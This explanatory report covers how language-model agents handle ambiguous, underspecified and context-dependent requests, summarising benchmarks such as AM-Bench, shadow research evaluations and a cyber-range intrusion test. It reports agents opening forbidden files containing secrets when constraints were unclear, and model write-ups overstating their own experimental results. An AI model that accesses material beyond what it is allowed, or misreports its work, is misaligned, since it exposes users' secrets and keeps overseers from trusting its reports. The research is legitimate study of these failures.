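# How language models reason under ambiguity, uncertainty and context-dependence, and what this means for security work

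## What makes a problem ambiguous, uncertain or context-dependent?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. With further training, such programs can answer questions, write software and operate other computers. The strongest of them solve very hard problems in mathematics and programming, where the question is fixed and someone can check the answer. Much ordinary work lacks one or both of those features. A colleague's request may have two readings or leave out a crucial detail, the evidence may support conflicting conclusions, or the right answer in one office may be wrong in another. Security work involves all of these problems at once, because defenders judge events from partial records and attackers try to look ordinary.

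A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka explains in *Components of A Coding Agent* that such a model spends more computation on working through and checking possible answers. An *agent* is a language model that acts through tools, such as a command line, over many steps. The model proposes a command, the surrounding software runs it and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the turn ends.

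That surrounding software is the *harness*. It supplies the model's context (the text available to the model), runs its tool calls and limits what it may do. Anthropic writes in the documentation for its coding product, "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." De Macedo (2026) warns in *What makes a harness a harness* that the word also has an older sense, a test suite that grades a system from outside after the work is over. From here on, it means the software that operates during the work. The harness matters particularly for ambiguous requests because it determines which local facts reach the model and whether the model can easily ask the user a question.

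### One branch and one login

Programmers keep parallel versions of a project, called branches, to try out changes without disturbing the main version. Suppose an engineer types "Delete branch temp-42" to an agent. If exactly one branch has that name and the engineer has the right to delete it, this is a *fully specified task*, meaning that its statement contains everything needed to determine the right answer or action.

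What "everything" covers is less obvious for actions than for sums. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts a list from the access-control model of NIST, the US standards agency. A safe decision depends on the action, the object it applies to, and the environment where it takes place, such as a contained development copy or a live system that others share. NIST's model also includes who is making the request, which the paper holds fixed. An instruction can specify any one of these clearly and leave another unspecified.

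A problem is *ambiguous* when its wording allows two or more reasonable readings. For example, if someone says "Delete the old branch" and three branches have sat untouched since spring, "old" could mean the one created first or the one that has gone longest without a change. Ji and colleagues build test instructions this way, replacing a unique name with a phrase like "the old one" that fits several candidates.

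"Clean up" has a different fault, *missing information*. The wording is clear, but the request leaves out a fact, goal or rule that the task needs, in this case what to clean up. A missing rule is the worst kind because the instruction can look complete. "Delete the temporary branches" looks complete even if the company keeps every branch that its lawyers are reviewing and the engineer forgot to mention that rule. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts such gaps by whether they affect the goal, the context or the constraints, and includes an ambiguous version and a missing-information version of each. In one task, the full request is to count the lines in a file. The ambiguous version asks for a suitable summary, and the missing-information version names the file but not what to produce.

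*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) gives an exact definition of missing information for problems that can be written as a set of variables, the values each may take, the constraints that link them, the values already known, and a target. Information is missing exactly when the constraints and the known values do not determine the target. The paper gives the example of Janet, who had some eggs and ate one, and asks how many she has now. This can be written as y = x₀ − x₁ with x₁ = 1, and we cannot compute y without x₀. A set of variables is *sufficient* if knowing their values would determine the target, and the best thing to ask for is the smallest such set, here x₀ alone. The definition is hard to apply to a request like "clean up", where nobody has written out the variables, but it shows that "the right question to ask" can have a precise meaning.

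A problem is *uncertain* when the question is clear but the available evidence leaves more than one answer possible, so rewording the question won't help. For example, an analyst might ask whether a login is an attack when the record shows a correct password, typed at 3 a.m. from a country where the account has never been active. A thief with a stolen password would leave that record, and so would an employee on holiday.

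Statisticians usually split uncertainty into two parts. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is noise or ambiguity in the task itself; *epistemic* uncertainty is the model's own lack of knowledge, which more data could reduce. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the standard decomposition. Take all the models that remain plausible after training and get a prediction from each. Then:

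total uncertainty = average uncertainty within each model + disagreement between models

If two equally plausible models each put the chance of an attack at 50%, the total uncertainty is one bit, and all of it is aleatoric. If one model puts the chance at 0% and the other at 100%, the average is still 50% and the total is still one bit, but all of it is epistemic because it comes from the models' disagreement. A company, however, deploys a single trained language model. The disagreement term is then always zero, so uncertainty from missing knowledge is counted as aleatoric.

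Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Position* that the split between epistemic uncertainty and irreducible noise breaks down for models that talk to people. Researchers disagree about the case where only two candidate models remain, one predicting 0% and the other 100%. Those who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between models call it maximal, while those who count the remaining models call it close to minimal. The paper adds that an unclear request looks like irreducible noise only if the model can't ask about it. This seems right, and it is a good reason to keep ambiguity and uncertainty apart. The engineer can clarify in one sentence which branch she meant, but she may not know who was behind the login.

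Finally, a *context-dependent problem* is one whose right answer depends on local facts that aren't in its wording. One example is the question "Is this login normal?" when an engineer has opened the payments database at 3 a.m. The login is normal if the rota has her on call that night, but if she is on leave, somebody should phone her. The question and the log entry are identical in both cases. Raschka gives a more everyday example, the request "fix the tests", where the agent may have to read the project's files to find out which command runs the tests.

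These categories overlap, and a problem can move from one to another. A request to clean up old branches stops being ambiguous once the agent lists the branches and finds only one that anybody would call old. Reading the rota changes how likely it is that the login was harmless, but doesn't prove it, because a thief might have the on-call engineer's password. Context-dependence is arguably just missing information too, but it's useful to distinguish the two by who holds that information. The engineer decides what to clean up, so the agent has to get that answer from her. The agent can read the rota on a server, so asking her for it wastes her time.

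### The same words in other papers

The vocabulary in the research can confuse readers. Li, Kim and Wang use "semantic ambiguity" for sentences that could translate into several different problems, and "underspecification" for a single problem with a value missing. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, make the same distinction. An ambiguous request leaves open which problem the user means to pose, while an underspecified one poses its problem clearly but leaves out information needed to solve it. By that definition, "delete the old branch" isn't underspecified.

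*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses "ambiguity" as the umbrella term and treats underspecification as one of its two types. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) does roughly the reverse, using "underspecified" for questions with a piece missing ("what's the capital?"), names shared by two things (the Giants are a football team and also a baseball team) and unstated standards ("the best smartwatches"). *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts* (2026) follows a usage from linguistics, in which ambiguous words, such as "bat", have separate meanings and get resolved to one of them, while underspecified words, such as "animal", are general and can stay open.

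From here on, an *underspecified task* is one whose statement leaves the right answer or action open because it is ambiguous or lacks information. *AM-Bench* uses the term in the same way. When papers use other terms, those terms need translating before the results can be compared.

### What a good response looks like

| Request | Kind of problem | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| "Delete branch temp-42" | Fully specified | Delete it |
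| "Delete the old branch" | Ambiguity | Ask which one, listing the candidates |
| "Clean up" | Missing information | Ask what to remove and what to leave alone |
| "Is this login an attack?" | Uncertainty | Give a probability and name the evidence that would change it |
| "Is this login normal?" | Context-dependence | Look up who is on call, then answer |

A *clarifying question* is a request to the user for the information that would settle an underspecified task. When neither the user nor any record can settle it, the remaining option is *abstention*, which means declining to give a single answer because the question or the evidence doesn't support one.

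The table is only a default, because asking has drawbacks too. Pu and colleagues point out that it interrupts the person, delays the work and, if the agent does it too much, loses the agent trust. Their ideal agent asks when the expected value of the answer outweighs these drawbacks. An agent can also state an assumption and carry on. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that search the web and write up what they find, distinguishes runs where the agent does this from runs where it asks and runs where it shows no awareness of the gap. Stating an assumption is reasonable for a written summary, which the reader can send back, but it's a poor approach to deleting things.

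Lin and colleagues point out that ambiguity in a request calls for a clarifying question, ignorance of a fact calls for looking it up or deferring to someone else, and an unreliable tool calls for running the query again or checking another source. An agent could be 60% confident for any of these reasons, so it can't choose the right response from a confidence number alone.

A single accuracy score can't grade answers to all of these problems. Accuracy compares an answer with a key, so a clarifying question scores no better than a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this kind of grading rewards guessing over admitting uncertainty. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right averages 0.1 points, which is more than "I don't know" earns. If each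 wrong answer instead loses a point, the same guess averages 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so abstaining scores better. Probabilities need a different kind of grading. An estimate that a login is 20% likely to be an attack isn't wrong just because the login turns out to be harmless, so the grader has to check many such estimates against how often they came true (their *calibration*). For context-dependent problems, the answer key has to change with the local facts.

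Ji and colleagues record separately whether an agent performed the intended action, whether it touched the wrong object, and whether it went further than the task required. They object to scoring agents by whether the job got done, because an agent that deletes the wrong branch has "done something", and one that forces through the deletion of a protected branch has done the task. Where the agent took no action, they distinguish asking from refusing, and both from stopping at a plan or a dry run. Stopping to ask can be the right thing to do, even though it leaves the task unfinished.

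### Taking information away on purpose

If an agent deletes the wrong branch, it may be bad at operating the tools, or it may not have been told which branch to delete. We can't tell which from the failure alone, and most of the evidence about models and ambiguity would be worthless without some way to distinguish lack of ability from lack of information.

Researchers usually isolate the effect of missing information with a *matched design*, which gives the same task with and without that information so that any difference comes from the information. If an agent reliably deletes the right branch when it has the name but goes wrong when it doesn't, its skill with the tools wasn't the obstacle. If it fails in both versions, researchers learn little about ambiguity. If it succeeds in both, it found or guessed the missing information. Models vary from run to run, so researchers repeat each version.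 *AM-Bench* runs every combination of task, version, model and harness three times.

Ji and colleagues keep the task fixed and vary only the instruction. They take 69 families of routine software operations, such as deleting stale branches, and write 32 instructions for each, or 2,208 in all, while keeping the files, the tools and the definition of the safe action the same. Pu and colleagues start with tasks on which agents show basic competence when given full information, then remove pieces of that information. They classify each gap by how the agents perform. A gap is "benign" if agents reliably fill it and succeed, "divergent" if the outcomes vary, and "outcome-critical" if agents always fail.

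The experiment can also run in the other direction. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle take vague questions from existing tests and have a model rewrite them to be fully specified, keeping the accepted answer fixed. The model is given that answer, so its rewrite could include hints. They find little shared wording between questions and answers, which partly eases this concern, and they treat the improvement as an upper bound. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, 2024) uses a looser version of the method, sorting a model's errors by whether the documents supplied with a question contained enough information to answer it. This is informative, but the two groups of questions may differ in other ways, so the comparison isn't matched.

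Removing information from a request can leave a different request that is still clear. Without the age range, "find me all users between the age of 18-34" becomes a request for all users. An agent that returns all users has made no mistake, but the old answer key marks it as a failure. Pu and colleagues look for such cases and discard them. *AM-Bench* deliberately creates a related difficulty by grading the agent's conduct against the full set of rules, including rules the agent never saw. A low score there measures the damage caused by leaving a rule unstated. It doesn't show that the model reasoned badly, since the model couldn't knowingly follow a rule it hadn't seen. Judging the model requires checking whether it could have noticed that something was missing and what it did about it.

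The laboratory versions also leave out some of what people rely on. Ji and colleagues concede that a real operator would have organizational context for working out which branch a coworker meant, and their isolated test environments don't reproduce it.

Li, Kim and Wang found models that could solve a complete problem but failed to pick the right question to ask when information was missing. Solving a problem and noticing what it lacks seem to be at least partly separate skills, so a test has to measure both.

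## How well do models reason when the question is fixed, and when it is open?

The strongest models now solve some fully specified problems that no one had solved before. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. He found the proof with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

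The Riemann hypothesis is that every non-trivial zero of the Riemann zeta function has real part 1/2. Each of these terms has one exact meaning, so it was always clear what a proof had to show. Claude's proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. Lean's community certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). People still have to confirm that the formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis, but that statement is short, and nobody has to read the other millions of lines to know that the proof is correct. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

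FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. Each problem has a definite answer that a program can check against a key. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of Tier 4, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The best score when the tier launched in July 2025 was about 5%. The two tests aren't exactly the same, but the revision can hardly explain such a large difference.

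The other striking result comes from a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which people or models practise attacks. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest range without human help. The institute fixed the network and the goal in advance but did not build in a route for the models to find. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

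Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. According to the article, the test was easier than a real attack because the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The missing security team matters most here, because no defender responded when the model guessed wrong. An attacker also learns quickly whether a step has worked, since a stolen password either opens the next machine or doesn't. An analyst judging whether an alert is a real attack rarely gets an answer that quickly.

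Models still fail at many problems even when the goal is fixed and clear. The security company Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on concrete objectives in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra met 63% of the objectives labelled easy, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of those labelled elite. Oddly, it did better on the hard objectives than on the medium ones.

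### Why a checkable answer helps

Part of the explanation is how developers train reasoning models. In *reinforcement learning*, the model makes many attempts at a problem, and each attempt gets a score, the *reward*. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at an equation and gets two right. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25. One common version of the method makes each right attempt more likely, in proportion to the 0.75 by which its reward exceeds the average, and each wrong attempt less likely, in proportion to its shortfall of 0.25. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

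A developer can repeat this over an enormous number of problems, because comparing an answer with a key or running a proof through Lean takes little compute. Research ideas have no answer key. A second model can judge them, but training then rewards whatever that model rates highly, including ideas it rates highly by mistake. Human judgments are an unreliable standard too. Anthropic's TASTE test has 92 pairs of research proposals, each labeled with the proposal that experienced AI safety researchers prefer. Anthropic deliberately looked for pairs on which people agree, but it still estimates that human researchers match the labels only 77% of the time, so a reward based on those labels would conflict with another expert's judgment nearly a quarter of the time.

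A check also helps after training, because an agent can use it to try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 99.4%. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model tends to repeat its own mistakes, so the true gain is smaller. The agent also has to recognise which attempt succeeded. If it can't, and picks one at random, its chance of success is back to 5%.

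METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a task whose result anyone can check by timing a script. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, randomly assigned people to work with one of two Claude models and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. People working with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match the results that people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast.

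It's harder to establish that checkable tasks improve *fastest*. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows that the best models' completion rate on well-scoped software tasks that would take a person at least an hour rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025. A fair comparison would need an equally long record for open-ended work, which people have only recently begun to measure.

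### Research without an answer key

An agent can have a clear question but no reliable way to tell whether it has answered it well. Much research is *open-ended* in this sense. The researcher has to decide which hypotheses to try, what evidence would settle them and when to give up.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this with what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent the central question of each of two unpublished papers submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other required building a detector for when the data fed to a certain kind of model no longer resemble what it was built for. The agent couldn't look up either answer, because neither was on the web. It ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with $3,000 of model use, rented processors for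 experiments, internet access and, after an extension, six days. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results on the conference's scale of 1 to 6.

They gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. But the agents handled the engineering well, reviewing the literature, repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments with little human help beyond a bug fix in the harness. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a forecast on this point had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

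The agents went wrong in interpreting their experiments. Their first hypotheses resembled the ones the human authors had started with, but they abandoned them after small tests on invented or hand-picked data. In the personas project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the detector project, the agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, with 110 hours left before the original deadline, and then argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the human authors, called that inference "a huge leap". The agent mistook uncertainty for an answer, since a seventh approach could still have worked after six had failed.

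Other models reviewed the agents' drafts. Over fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. David Africa, who co-wrote the personas paper, observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models may be better at judging research than at producing it. If so, developers could use the judgments as a reward, and models might start to improve at open-ended research the way they have at mathematics. But both of the reviewed papers were bad. A reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as discerning, so the experiment can't show that the reviews were good. A fair test would include some strong papers.

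The study has other weaknesses, most of them listed in the paper. It covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and had their own preferred approach to the question. The agents had to submit a paper, with no option to abstain, which may have pushed the detector agent towards its sweeping negative conclusion. No human researcher tried the same questions in six days, and the original research took months. The low grades therefore show that the agents fell short of a good conference paper, but not how far they fell short of a person under the same deadline. However, a repeat of the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness produced much the same failures, so a quirk of one model or harness is unlikely to fully explain them.

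Epoch AI's InnovationEval, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), sets a narrower problem. An agent has to invent a training method that improves a model as much as a recent human invention the agent has never seen. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, after experiments costing thousands of dollars. Their write-ups overstated these results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their results aren't directly comparable.

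Kirgis and colleagues say that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so its score of 2% may partly reflect that limit. The two studies' findings on honesty also differ. Kirgis and colleagues found agents that dropped their more marketable claims and hedged until the text was hard to follow, which is nearly the opposite of overstating.

A third study, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), suggests the opposite. It compared models with 24 recruited experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model or expert designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent always ran the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task. By this measure, models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. These results are hard to reconcile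 with the idea that models lack research judgment, or that this judgment improves slowly because nobody can compute a reward for it.

The findings may be compatible. Kirgis and colleagues used Opus 4.8, which is older than Opus 5.5, and the tasks also differ. A test can rate one attempt as 2.3 times as efficient as another only if it has a common measure of what each achieved, and there is no such measure for a NeurIPS paper. A model could be very good at picking the next experiment towards a measurable result and still be poor at noticing that a project isn't worth continuing.

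Newer models haven't closed the gap in ordinary office work either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities, met the standard the organisation expects of its employees.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games deliberately presented without instructions or a stated goal. The player has to try actions, see what happens and work out what counts as winning. This makes it closer than the mathematics tests to the problems that a vague request creates.

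In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a different one. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. While playing, it wrote down the game's mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand and used them to plan its moves. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100% with the second kind of harness.

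The two harnesses differ in what they retain between moves. The standard one keeps only the notes the model saves, while the other preserves the model's private reasoning and condenses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. The newsletter *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The official harness at the time had discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so a good part of the model's apparent inability to cope without instructions came from losing what the last few moves had revealed.

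These games are more forgiving than an unclear request from a colleague. The goal is hidden but fixed, and completing a level confirms that the player has found it. A wrong guess wastes a few moves, but an agent that misreads "delete the old branch" may not find out until someone looks for the branch.

### Is openness what makes the difference?

Compared side by side, the results look more complicated than models doing well when the question is fixed and badly when it is open. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims made for language models, predicted something like this simpler pattern. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called the model impressive but expected it to perform best where answers can be verified and to have "loads of problems" on open-ended tasks in the real world.

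| Test | What the model had to find | What told it how it was doing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | A proof | Lean's check of each step | Proved, with a mathematician's guidance |
| Zero Energy | A way into the network | Whether each step of the attack worked | Solved in every completed run |
| ARC-AGI-3 | The rules and the goal | Completing a level | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
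| InnovationEval | A new training method | Its own experiments | 15% and 2% of the human method's gain |
| Shadow evaluations | Data, methods and a convincing answer | Reviews by other models | Two rejections |

The best models succeed on ARC-AGI-3 even though it hides the goal, but models mostly failed on InnovationEval, which has a goal that anyone can measure. Prime Intellect, an AI company, saw something similar when it had agents try to improve a fixed score without internet access. The models differed greatly in how well they chose experiments and read noisy results, but no run produced a fundamentally new method. Inventing a method seems to be hard for these models even when the goal is clear.

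Some failures in the shadow evaluations involved fixed requirements. The conference had a nine-page limit, which a program could easily check, but both agents ran onto a tenth page. They also ignored explicit instructions about how long to explore. Kirgis and colleagues attribute this to the agents losing track of instructions over several days, which is a problem with the task's length rather than its openness.

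A model has apparently succeeded with a loose request at least once. The Decoder, a news site, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller OpenAI model, Luna, from a fairly underspecified prompt. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI doesn't mention this work in the 81-page document it published about GPT-5.6 Sol, so outsiders have little evidence for judging the report. If the report is right, GPT-5.6 Sol probably succeeded because training produces scores throughout, and an agent can use those to guide its work even when its instructions lack detail.

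That suggests a better version of the simple story, in which what matters is whether the agent gets prompt and trustworthy feedback. This version fits most of the table, though InnovationEval still doesn't fit well. It also suggests writing a check where one is missing. *Into the Unknown* (2026) tries this with 15 open research problems. For each one, a researcher proposes a follow-up to their own earlier paper and says what success would look like, and the benchmark turns those conditions into specific questions that an automated judge can answer. This requires somebody to know beforehand roughly what a good answer looks like, which isn't possible for the most original research.

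Even this version relies on comparing tasks that differ in too many ways. Writing a conference paper takes longer than breaking into Zero Energy, and it may also be harder. The models differ too. Kirgis and colleagues tested Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, while the models that succeeded on the cyber range were GPT-6 Astra and its successor. GPT-5.6 Sol failed there as well. Some weaknesses have already faded between generations. Kirgis and colleagues cite a board game at which Opus 4.8 and its contemporaries didn't improve even after 30 tries with a notepad. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Fable 5.2 and two Gemini 4 models now improve substantially over ten tries.

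*TasteVal* removes one of these complications by having the same coding agent run everyone's experiments, so programming skill can't explain why Opus 5.5 beat the experts. But the study compares models with people on open-ended tasks, rather than open-ended tasks with fixed ones, so it doesn't show how much better Opus 5.5 would have done with a clearer question.

These cases involve almost no ambiguity in the strict sense. The questions in the two NeurIPS papers had a clear meaning, and the agents seem to have understood them. A clarifying question would not have rescued the detector project, because anyone able to answer it would have had to reveal their own findings. A vague instruction to delete a branch is a much smaller problem, which the engineer can solve with one sentence. Measuring how much that sentence helps requires a matched comparison of tasks with and without it.

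## What happens when the same task loses some of its information?

*AM-Bench*, which Huang and colleagues released in October 2026, makes this comparison across 48 practical jobs, such as setting the permissions on a shared directory, transcribing audio and writing a report from a website's access log. Each job comes in seven versions. One gives the agent everything it needs, and the other six make the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. The goal is the result the user wants, the context includes details such as which files to use and where to submit the work, and the constraints are rules about what the agent may open or change.

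The study tested five models: GPT-5.6 Sol, the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and V4 Flash, and GLM-5.3. Each model attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 48 × 7 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 20,160 runs.

*Completion* is the share of runs in which the agent produced the required result and took the required steps. *Compliance* is the share in which it broke none of the rules in the full version of the task, including any left out of the version it received. *Success* is the share that met both standards.

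| Version of the task | Completion | Compliance | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully specified | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Each kind of gap lowered Success on at least 45 of the 48 tasks, so a few badly written tasks can't explain the drop.

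### Unfinished work, long searches and broken rules

When the goal was unclear, agents mostly failed to finish. Completion averaged 57 points lower across the ambiguous and missing versions than with the full request. The agents rarely did anything forbidden. In 80% of the missing-goal runs, the agent kept to the rules but left the job incomplete.

Ambiguous context also left a lot of work unfinished, and it made agents search the longest. They used about 67,000 more tokens (words or pieces of words) per run than the 107,000 they used with full information. Huang and colleagues suspect that the agents used many of the extra tokens to compare possible data sources. In the one pairing the researchers examined more closely, GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness, the agent consulted an irrelevant source in 75% of ambiguous-context runs and about 1% of fully specified runs.

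Unclear constraints barely affected Completion, but Compliance fell by 73 points on average. This is the most worrying failure, because checking the finished work may not reveal it. In one task, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a report from an access log in two harnesses, with three runs under clear constraints and three under ambiguous ones in each. All twelve reports were byte-for-byte identical, but in four of the six runs with ambiguous constraints, the model had opened forbidden material, some of which contained secrets.

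Repeated runs suggest that many of the remaining successes were guesses. With full information, 85% of the combinations of task, model and harness succeeded at least once in three runs, and 67% succeeded every time. With an ambiguous goal, 40% succeeded at least once but only 11% every time. An agent that had worked out what the user wanted would presumably do so again on the next run.

A model's score with full information was also a poor guide to its score without it.

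| Model | Success, fully specified | Success, average of the six incomplete versions | Incomplete runs in which it asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84% | 17% | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 82% | 14% | 7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 82% | 25% | 16% |
| GLM-5.3 | 69% | 24% | 15% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 20% | 18% |

The two GPT models fell from the top of the ranking to the bottom when the task lost some of its information, although V4 Flash had been very close to them at the start. The GPT models asked questions less often than the other models, so asking didn't cause their drop. They more often stopped before time ran out with the job unfinished. That lowers the score, but an agent that stops early does less harm than one that guesses and deletes the wrong branch.

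The effect of changing the harness depended on the model. Switching from the OpenClaw harness to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's average Success on the incomplete versions by 8.6 points but lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1 points.

### What would answers have been worth?

Nobody replied to the agents' questions in *AM-Bench*, so an agent that asked and waited could not finish. To estimate what replies would have achieved, Huang and colleagues take each run in which the agent asked for something and replace its result with the average result of the same model and harness on the fully specified version of the task:

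estimated success = (1 − C) × J + C × F

Here C is 1 if the agent asked a question and 0 if it didn't, J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and F is the average success of the three matching runs with full information.

In the missing-goal version, agents asked a question in 31.8% of runs, and 95.2% of those runs failed. With full information, the same agents succeeded on the same tasks 80.3% of the time. At that rate, replies would have rescued 0.952 × 0.803 = 76.4% of the runs with questions. The calculation subtracts 0.9 points because the few runs that had succeeded anyway get lower replacement scores. The overall gain would be 0.318 × (0.764 − 0.009), or about 24 points, raising Success from 12.5% to 36.6%.

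By the same calculation, success with an ambiguous goal rises only from 25.0% to 31.6%, because agents asked in just 13.2% of those runs. Leaving the goal out would then do less damage than stating it ambiguously. Agents seem to notice a missing goal more easily than an ambiguous one.

When constraints were missing, agents asked a question in only 4.9% of runs, so replies would have raised Success from zero to only an estimated 3.2%. An agent has little reason to ask about a rule when nothing in the request suggests that one exists.

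How often an agent asked also depended heavily on the harness. Agents in NullClaw asked in 26.6% of the incomplete runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47% of its runs in NullClaw and 3% in OpenClaw, so describing it simply as a model that asks or a model that doesn't would be misleading.

The estimate is generous because it assumes that the user's reply supplies everything missing and that the agent then performs as if it had known from the start. It also ignores any rules the agent broke before asking. Even so, the estimate doesn't exceed 37% for any incomplete version of the task, because most of the failing agents never asked.

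### Which of these results hold up?

The 0.0% for missing constraints is weak evidence about the models' judgment. One task asks the agent to find times for a customer meeting. The full request forbids it to open certain protected files, and the tool that opens one of them carries a warning that it exposes credentials. The missing-constraint version removes both the prohibition and the warning, then tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". This invites the agent to open files that the grader still treats as forbidden, so a careful human assistant would probably fail this test too.

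The ambiguous-constraint version is somewhat fairer. Its instructions still prohibit the agent from retrieving clearly secret material, but they describe the protected files as part of the normal submission process. The 46.6% compliance rate therefore reflects both poor judgment and misleading labels, and the experiment can't separate the two.

Agents got no replies to their questions, so asking could lower their Success scores even though it was often the right response. The missing-goal version of the line-counting task, for instance, contains no request. A fairer measure is the share of runs in which the agent neither succeeded nor asked a question. The published rates imply that this share was 57% with a missing goal, 63% with an ambiguous goal, between 62% and 67% with unclear context, and at most 23.5% with full information. So agents did much worse without the information, even when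 asking isn't counted against them.

The runs also had a limit of 300 seconds, which is short for work like this. The limit cut off 9.5% of the ambiguous-context runs, the highest proportion in any version. Even if all of those runs had succeeded, Success would have been about 37%, still less than half the fully specified score. However, the limit distorts the comparison between models. DeepSeek V4 Pro ran out of time before finishing in 17.5% of its incomplete runs, and V4 Flash in 0.3%, so V4 Pro's low position may partly reflect slowness.

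It seems safe to conclude that unclear goals and context make agents much less likely to do what the user wanted, and that unclear rules lead to finished work that breaks them. It also seems safe to say that scores on complete requests don't predict the ranking on incomplete ones, since neither questions nor the time limit can explain why the GPT models fell in the ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the incomplete versions for the researchers to review, but this evidently gave it no advantage.

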